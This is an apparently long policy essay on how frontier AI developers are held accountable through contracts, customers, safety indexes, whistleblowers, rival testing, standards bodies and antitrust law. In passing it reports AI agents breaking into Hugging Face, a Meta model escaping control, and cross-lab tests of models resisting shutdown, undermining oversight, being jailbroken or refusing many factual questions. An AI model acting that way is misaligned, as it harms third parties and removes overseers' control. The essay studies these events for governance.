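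Anthropic's computing contracts give it a financial reason not to delay a model. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi, counted about $450 billion of cloud commitments over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Even over ten years, that averages $45 billion a year, more than Anthropic's $35 billion in revenue in the year to September 2026. Anthropic needs rapid growth to pay these bills, and a delayed model would mean less revenue.

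But Anthropic could afford a pause. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and expected another $79.4 billion from the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together, these would cover the cloud payments alone for at least three years. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing models, and said that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

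Anthropic's prospectus is less reassuring because, as thezvi reads it, the company will not slow down alone and says it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. In February 2026 Anthropic had already weakened a rule about pausing work on dangerous models, so that it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Its rivals therefore seem to put more immediate pressure on it than its creditors do. Investors add to that pressure by funding several developers at once and valuing each one partly on whether it keeps up with the others.

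### What business customers punish

Amodei has argued that safety also attracts customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that he told *Fortune* that companies want models they can easily control and understand. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its customers' accounts has to be able to defend that decision if something goes wrong, particularly now that some insurers are excluding AI from their policies.

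Business customers have the power to insist that AI developers meet their demands. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, so they can cut their spending without waiting for a subscription to end. Its five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue, or more than $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic warned that some large customers could reduce their spending or stop altogether.

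There is little sign that customers left in large numbers after the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company's revenue figures imply that it took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the dispute broke out, and $11.6 billion in the second. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Some customers may have left in protest or out of caution, and others may have joined because they admired the company's stand, but demand was growing so fast that neither effect is visible in the totals.

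Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when it lost ground to OpenAI and others. Thezvi blames several unpopular Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI and Fable's data retention problems. In the same quarter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it still gained on Anthropic. Customers quickly punished Anthropic for disappointing products, and perhaps for a threat to their own confidential data. They had less reason to punish OpenAI for an accident that harmed another company.

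Amodei is therefore probably right about the risks that buyers bear themselves. A business has good reason to pay for a model that does not leak its files or delete its database. It has much less reason to pay extra, or accept a weaker model, from a developer that guards carefully against other people using the technology to make a biological weapon.

Hadfield and Freedman suggest that companies and governments could refuse to buy from developers that have not passed an independent check. Five customers provide a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so a few large buyers might be able to make it agree to a check. But each buyer would have to be willing to give up a useful model while its competitors kept using it. Hadfield and Freedman want governments to set minimum standards for everyone, partly because a voluntary standard lets a careless developer undercut a responsible one.

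## The case for publicity: rankings, whistleblowers and public opinion

A developer whose customers and investors are happy may still worry about what its own researchers think. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that AI companies fear exposure because staff who decide they work for "the bad guys" may leave, and talented people may refuse to join. Many employees also want their company to behave well, so outside criticism helps them in arguments with their managers. Developers also need politicians who will let them build data centres, and users who trust their chatbots with private information. Publicity can also work faster than legislation, since a journalist or former employee can publish within hours, while a legislature may take years to pass a law.

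Anthropic partly gave way to public criticism in autumn 2026. It had privately circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could stop the training of a model only if the commerce secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent. Any order would have expired after 45 days, and the bill would have overridden most of the main state AI laws. When the text leaked, critics attacked it, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Nobody had fined or sued the company, so publicity probably caused the change. According to Wiblin, however, Anthropic still did not propose to let states halt training themselves, which was his main objection.

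### How the scorecards work

Rankings let journalists compare companies without reading hundreds of pages of safety documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure". The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, gathers public documents and sends each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then give each company a letter grade in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms. The experts decide for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute converts the letters into numbers (4 for an A, 2 for a C) and averages them. It keeps each expert's grades confidential.

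Anthropic came first in July 2026 with a score of 2.66, a C+. No company scored above D+ for "existential safety", which covers the danger of losing control of much more capable AI.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose, not how safely they behave. The researchers, most of them at Stanford and other universities, score each company on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing and other resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it. One indicator covers the five largest sources of licensed training data, and another covers whether the company measured how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reports. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

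| Company | Safety index, December 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | −5 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | −14 |
| Google (DeepMind) | C | C | −6 |
| Meta | D | D+ | −29 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | No score |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | No score in 2024 |
| xAI | D | F | No score in 2024 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No score in 2024 |
| Mistral | No grade | F | −37 |

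The leading companies' safety grades have risen since the first edition in November 2024, when Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. But since December 2025, four companies' grades have fallen and only Meta's has improved.

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall is artificial, because the researchers added some low-scoring companies and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several indicators harder to satisfy. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025.

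### Whether a low score changes anything

The best evidence that scorecards can change a company's conduct comes from the second transparency index, in 2024. The first had relied on what companies had already published, but for the second, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Every company scored in both editions disclosed something new, on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing they had used in training. The link to the index is more than a correlation, because the companies published this information in reports written for it. But the improvement didn't last, and the low scores of 2023 may not have caused it, since a direct request from researchers might have been enough.

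The evidence for the safety index is weaker. Between November 2024 and July 2026, Meta rose from an F to a D+ and published a safety framework, then a more detailed one. But the Future of Life Institute itself notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. The law explains these changes at least as well as the grades do. Although the index covered earlier promises to pause, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped theirs, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports.

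Wan and colleagues suggest why the pressure is limited. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle, which suggests that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The three most transparent companies sell mainly to businesses, which fits poorly with Grant and Keohane's expectation that consumer brands feel reputational pressure most. This may mean that business customers' demands for documents matter more than press coverage.

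Companies can also improve their scores without becoming safer. The Future of Life Institute tells each company how to raise its grade with "relatively modest effort", and much of the advice concerns publishing policies. Its reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. In the transparency index, companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures effort spent on paperwork.

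This objection has less force against the transparency index, which is meant to encourage disclosure. The safety index relies on its reviewers' judgement to catch gaps between a company's policy and its conduct, as they did at Meta. Even so, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Companies also have a political reason to dismiss a bad grade, because the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026.

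### Staff letters and resignations

Employees know things that outside graders can't look up, and a company can't easily replace its best researchers. In February 2026, hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands over domestic surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. OpenAI later stated that its Pentagon contracts exclude both uses. The letter may have contributed to those limits, but OpenAI had other reasons to want them, and no public evidence connects them to the letter.

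A larger letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", put much less pressure on employers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. A rough count in thezvi (2026), *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. The letter was therefore closer to joint lobbying by staff and managers than to staff holding managers to account. Yet 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026),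 in *Pacing the Frontier*, so some employees may have thought it risky to sign even a letter their chief executive supported.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He accused them of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what its developers intend), publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

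The companies made several concessions that week. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and dropped its opposition to four California bills. Governor Newsom signed two of them the next day. That Friday, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and on Saturday Altman promised evaluators wider access.

Coxon probably caused less of this than the timing suggests. AI Central dates OpenAI's announcement to the same Tuesday as his resignation, and paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that he posted in the evening, Pacific time, so OpenAI had almost certainly made its decision beforehand. AI Central traces the week's events to the Hugging Face break-in, which Amodei also cited when explaining why he wanted the industry to slow down. Publicity still mattered, because OpenAI disclosed the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, as Koch (2026)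 notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. But news of an actual accident seems to have influenced the companies more than a researcher's warning did.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to a congressional letter described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. When OpenAI later replayed the events with new monitoring tools, the tools flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead, so better monitoring might have prevented it. The warning went only to executives, who had a reason to delay acting on it, and the public heard of it only after the break-in.

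Soon after Altman's promise to evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside groups investigating the break-in. OpenAI accused all three of mishandling sensitive information. They deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he called the stated reason a pretext.

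OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company is entitled to punish leaks of real secrets, but the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI is right. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three researchers warned this was already happening.

The publicity had some effect, though neither of the responses it drew gave the researchers their jobs back. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and would keep working with outside evaluators. Twenty House Democrats sent the company 11 sets of questions and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

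### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports a breach of the law to the authorities. Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents are also protected if they report a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken a law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update anyone who uses it monthly on the company's response, and inform the board every quarter. If a company retaliates, the employee can sue for damages, and the law shifts the burden of proof in the employee's favour.

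The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds large gaps in the law. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which an employee may find impossible to judge in advance. Contractors have no protection, although developers often use them to test models. The state can impose a fine of at most $10,000 for retaliation. A panel convened by the governor had recommended covering contractors and third parties, but lawmakers narrowed the protections while bargaining with industry in the final weeks, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

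SB 53 also does little to protect employees who go public. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but does not mention journalists or safety groups. On its face, it would not have protected Coxon for his posts if he had stayed at Anthropic, nor would it protect a researcher who took a concern to an outside evaluator. An employee who follows the law may give officials valuable information that the public never learns.

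Nobody outside government yet knows how often employees have used the new channel, but the attorney general must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips. The clearest known example of whistleblowing at an AI company relied on older securities law. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that the company's contracts required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities (The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs*). A federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover the whole country. Senators introduced it in May 2025 and 22 groups wrote in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but LegisLetter's *S. 1792*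 records no action since the bill was referred to a committee that month.

### Public opinion and fading attention

Americans are unhappy about the data centres that AI needs. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed having one in their own area. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, also cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of the year. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict construction.

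These delays are expensive for developers but are a poor incentive for safety, because people who object to noise or electricity bills will oppose a careful company's data centre as readily as a reckless one's. The polls also show little about which developers people trust.

Discontent over data centres may still have helped Coxon's warning spread. His post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg also mentions the "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true warnings as well as false ones, so Coxon's larger audience is not evidence that he was more right than Leike.

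Attention usually fades, and Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon left people anxious without telling them what to do. Defenders of publicity can answer that brief attention is enough if somebody turns it into a rule, as Newsom did by signing bills that were already on his desk. Critics can also return to companies' past statements, as Senator Bernie Sanders did in August when he quoted old promises to pause back at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a letter (reproduced by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Scorecards help by appearing regularly. Meta's Oversight Board does something similar when it tracks and publishes whether Meta has followed the board's non-binding recommendations, as Just Security describes.

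### Warnings as marketing

Saying that a product could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which is useful to a company about to sell shares. AI Central adds that the rules developers now request would burden smaller rivals more. It argues that the rules would be unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, because these developers have no central organisation to inspect. That is overstated, since Mistral and DeepSeek are companies with central organisations. But it is reasonable to suspect that developers' warnings and proposals serve their own interests. Altman said that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

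Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing trick and wrote that many executives sound calmer in public than in private (his posts appear in Croatian in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*). O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July letter, vouches in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* for the sincerity of the signatories he knows. Better evidence than either man's word comes from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent already gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, well before either company planned to list its shares. A warning can be both sincere and commercially useful, so it is more informative to ask what the speaker gave up by making it. Coxon gave up his job, while Amodei has given up much less, although letting evaluators into Anthropic could prove uncomfortable.

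Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, while setting out a plan to keep building. Publicity works best against a company that hides something or breaks its word, and much less well against one that openly admits the danger and argues that stopping alone would only give the lead to somebody less careful.

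## The case for rivals monitoring one another

Journalists, investors and many officials can't tell whether a developer's safety tests were any good. Engineers at a rival company often can, because they train similar models and run similar tests. They also have a motive to speak up, since a competitor's failure may bring their own company customers and recruits. Advocates of peer accountability argue that only rivals have both the knowledge to judge a developer quickly and a reason to expose it. This is slightly exaggerated, because Britain's AI Security Institute also has the knowledge, though few other public bodies do.

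Rivals can also put pressure on one another by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes what happened when recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice and he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name such a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what recruits care about.

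Amazon's part in the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a rival's discovery can hurt a developer. According to thezvi in *AI #173*, Amazon told the Trump administration about a flaw its researchers found, and the export directive followed within days of the model's launch. By Anthropic's account in TechCentral, the researchers had only asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which less capable models could also do. Amazon had the expertise to find the problem fast, but the penalty looks out of proportion to the flaw. Amazon is also an unusual rival, because it owns shares in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

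### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers mainly exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. xAI was the only major American developer outside it in July 2026.

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks specific to frontier AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models, dangerous new abilities such as designing biological weapons, and flaws such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began using the Forum to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models by training on the models' answers, according to *Frontier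 Model Forum*, a commentary that cites Bloomberg.

The exchange probably makes members' models safer, since a company that learns of a new trick can block it before anyone tries it on its model. But it helps members cooperate against outsiders more than it holds them accountable to one another. They share voluntarily because they all gain from stopping thieves and copyists, and telling a rival about a weakness is different from judging whether the rival was careless.

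### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They switched off some of the usual safeguards for the tests and published the results that August.

Anthropic tested in simulations whether four OpenAI models would flatter users, help people do harm, resist being shut down or undermine human oversight. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help with harmful tasks such as making drugs or planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall.

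OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were very good at following a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted, but they were easier to jailbreak than o3. On factual questions meant to provoke mistakes, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models declined far less often and gave more wrong answers.

Each company found real faults in the other's products and admitted that its rival did better at something, so neither was merely attacking or praising the other. But the models they tested were already on sale, and neither company examined how the other trained or monitored its unreleased models, which is where the failures of 2026 occurred. Either company could also refuse to take part, and neither faced a penalty for a bad result.

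### Whether one disclosure leads to others

Anthropic's search of about 141,000 test transcripts is the best evidence that one company's disclosure can prompt another's. Anthropic already had the transcripts, but it found the four incidents in them only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. According to Senator Sanders's August letter, which thezvi reproduces, Meta also reported after an internal review that a model had escaped its control. The evidence of a link is weaker for Meta, because the letter shows little more than the order of events. The European Commission also gained its power to fine developers that August, which gave every company another reason to look for incidents.

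When one company admits an accident, its rivals have more reason to admit theirs. The first company takes most of the criticism, and those that follow can say that the whole industry has the problem. A company that keeps quiet risks looking deceitful if the organisation it harmed goes public. But each company still decides how hard to search its own records, and no rival checked Anthropic's or Meta's work.

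Altman said the accident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reports. Anthropic also paused some training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In September, Amodei urged all frontier developers to act as if the accident had happened to them.

### Hassabis's standards body

The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would give this informal pressure a permanent institution. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it.

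*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, sets out the full plan. The body would set minimum scores on a group of ability tests, and any model that reached them would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether anyone could download it. Less capable models would be exempt. Defining frontier models by test scores avoids the loophole in compute thresholds that o1-mini exposed.

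Developers would submit each frontier model to the body for up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get round its safeguards. Developers would help write the tests at first. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. Participation would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable, after which a model would have to pass before anyone could offer it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

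Industry would provide most of the money that Hassabis thinks the body needs to hire experts and run large tests. TechCentral reports that independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Hassabis expects companies to want the title of "Frontier Lab" for its prestige. This is close to peer accountability as Grant and Keohane describe it, because the reward is standing among similar organisations.

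FINRA's record is discouraging. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none, though a consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. An AI body could be even more dependent on the firms it oversees, because a handful of developers would fund it and could together threaten its budget, whereas FINRA draws its income from thousands of firms.

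Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told *Fortune* that he understood the case for making the tests voluntary at first, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory. Kahn adds that the scheme would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military. The scheme would also have missed the Hugging Face break-in, as would the release tests in Amodei's June plan.

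The idea still has political support. David Sacks, who usually opposes licensing technology companies, preferred it to direct federal regulation. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was reviewing a version under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate to such bodies and supervise them. But the White House's September accord did not create a common tester.

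### Why no firm slows alone

Hassabis's body could coordinate a slowdown, but developers could also slow down individually. An example with invented numbers illustrates why they mostly do not.

Suppose two developers each earn 5 if they work at the same speed. If one races while the other slows, the racer takes 3 from its rival, so it earns 8 and the rival earns 2. But each developer that races also makes an accident more likely, and that added risk costs both developers 2 each. The table shows what each earns after subtracting the cost of accidents.

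| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 0, B earns 6 |
| **A races** | A earns 6, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

If company B slows, company A earns 6 by racing and 5 by slowing. If B races, A earns 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B. Both race and earn 1, although they could have earned 5 each by slowing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers leave out harm to everybody else, so the public would gain even more than the companies from a joint slowdown.

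The conclusion depends on how dangerous racing is. In the example, a company that races gains 3 in business and loses 2 from the added danger. If it lost 4, it would do better to slow down even if its rival kept racing. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, thinks frontier AI developers are already in this position. He denies that they face a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that if one stopped, others would find it easier to follow. In August thezvi was not yet convinced, but after the Hugging Face break-in had become less sure that Irving was wrong.

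Sometimes each developer would willingly slow down if it were certain that the other would too. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute calls this situation "Trust", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Reliable inspection could be enough to get both to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by cheating even when it knows its rival is keeping the agreement, so inspection works only if the company also expects to be penalized for cheating.

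The penalty could simply be that the rival starts racing again. In the table, a cheat gains 1 until its rival notices, then loses 4 in every later round because both are racing. Quick detection would make such an agreement much more stable. But the threat would fail if self-improving AI gave the cheat an unbeatable lead before anybody noticed.

Experience mostly fits the prisoner's dilemma. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

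The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after the break-in are partial exceptions. Anthropic has also delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Amodei said in a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Six weeks is a meaningful but modest delay in a fast race. METR, an AI evaluation group that Felstead cites, estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months.

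### Amodei's plan for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposes a way out of the dilemma. He argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He wants developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but not to stop. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

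Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each developer, who could check whether it was keeping to an agreed pace. Anthropic promised to accept such evaluators whatever its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei wants laws to bind all of them, but because legislation is slow, he wants companies to start setting standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

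Finally, the United States would seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and an even harder one would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains. Amodei thinks a complete global pause is unlikely because it would be hard to verify. Meanwhile, he would restrict China's access to advanced chips so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

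In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law that would require developers to assess risks and submit to tests and audits, and would limit how far AI could take over its own development. Unlike a voluntary pact, regulation covers companies that refuse to cooperate, as he wrote in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

The plan's weakest part is measurement. Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, but The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the companies could partly solve this, but China would have to admit them too, and they would need something to measure. In November OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict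 text, had fallen over time. It asked rivals to do the same and suggested using the figures to set the pace, according to thezvi, in *AI #196*. A single number like this would miss improvements from later stages of training.

### What antitrust law allows

Even if developers could verify a slowdown, American law might forbid them to agree on one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, usually including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

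The legal risk depends on how the scheme is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. A developer whose model failed would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until somebody had dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because the law punishes agreements, but a formal pact would be very risky. The arrangement would be easier to defend if each company signed a separate contract with the same auditor and the auditor ordered the pauses, though one company's failed test would still halt its competitors' work.

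To escape the prisoner's dilemma, developers need firm promises, inspections and penalties for cheating, but a claimant would use these to prove an illegal agreement. Pleading safety might not help. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic if the danger were a catastrophe that harmed people outside the market. But a company could spend years in litigation finding out, and it would owe three times the damages if it lost.

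Amodei's September essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) says the waiver would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several experts agreed with him and pointed to earlier guidance that lets companies share cybersecurity information. They are probably right that developers can exchange warnings without a waiver, but an agreement to release fewer models, or to release them later, is much harder to defend.

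Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. The claimants, who do not argue that the safety concerns are fake, cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the law might forbid their plan, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that they went ahead anyway. Several companies saying they favour slower progress does not prove that they agreed on it. A signed pact would be stronger evidence, so the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against putting a real commitment in writing.

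### Safety or entrenchment

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, objected to the waiver three days after Amodei's essay appeared. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

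Ferguson's objection is more persuasive against the combination than against the waiver alone. If only the leading companies slowed down, Cohere, Meta and Chinese developers could catch up, so the slowdown would be a poor way to protect a monopoly. Compulsory audits and tests, which burden small companies more, could stop them from catching up. But a pact could still harm customers, who would wait longer for better products and might pay more for existing ones.

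Narrower arrangements could answer part of this criticism. In a March Lawfare article, Felstead suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC publish guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, would use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make government-approved voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust suits. These agreements would cover sharing safety practices, reporting incidents, paying for independent tests and, if necessary, coordinating delays.

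Felstead would prefer that Congress require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Companies that obeyed such a law would not be conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Ferguson's suspicion would then apply to the statute.

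## Negotiated commitments, and whether they lead to law or replace it

Congress has not passed the kind of law Felstead wants. Since 2023 the White House has instead asked developers for public promises, and British, South Korean and European officials have also obtained promises. Some people hope these promises will lead to law, while others fear they give politicians a reason not to pass any.

### Why companies sign

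An unenforceable promise places little burden on a company, and it may influence later rules. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, partly in the hope that such policies would become industry standards or inform legislation, as Anthropic (2026) recalls. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea with METR and now works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if politicians took AI risk seriously, he hoped they would treat companies' existing practices as a "floor" for regulation. A company whose own policy becomes the floor has already done most of what it needs to do to comply.

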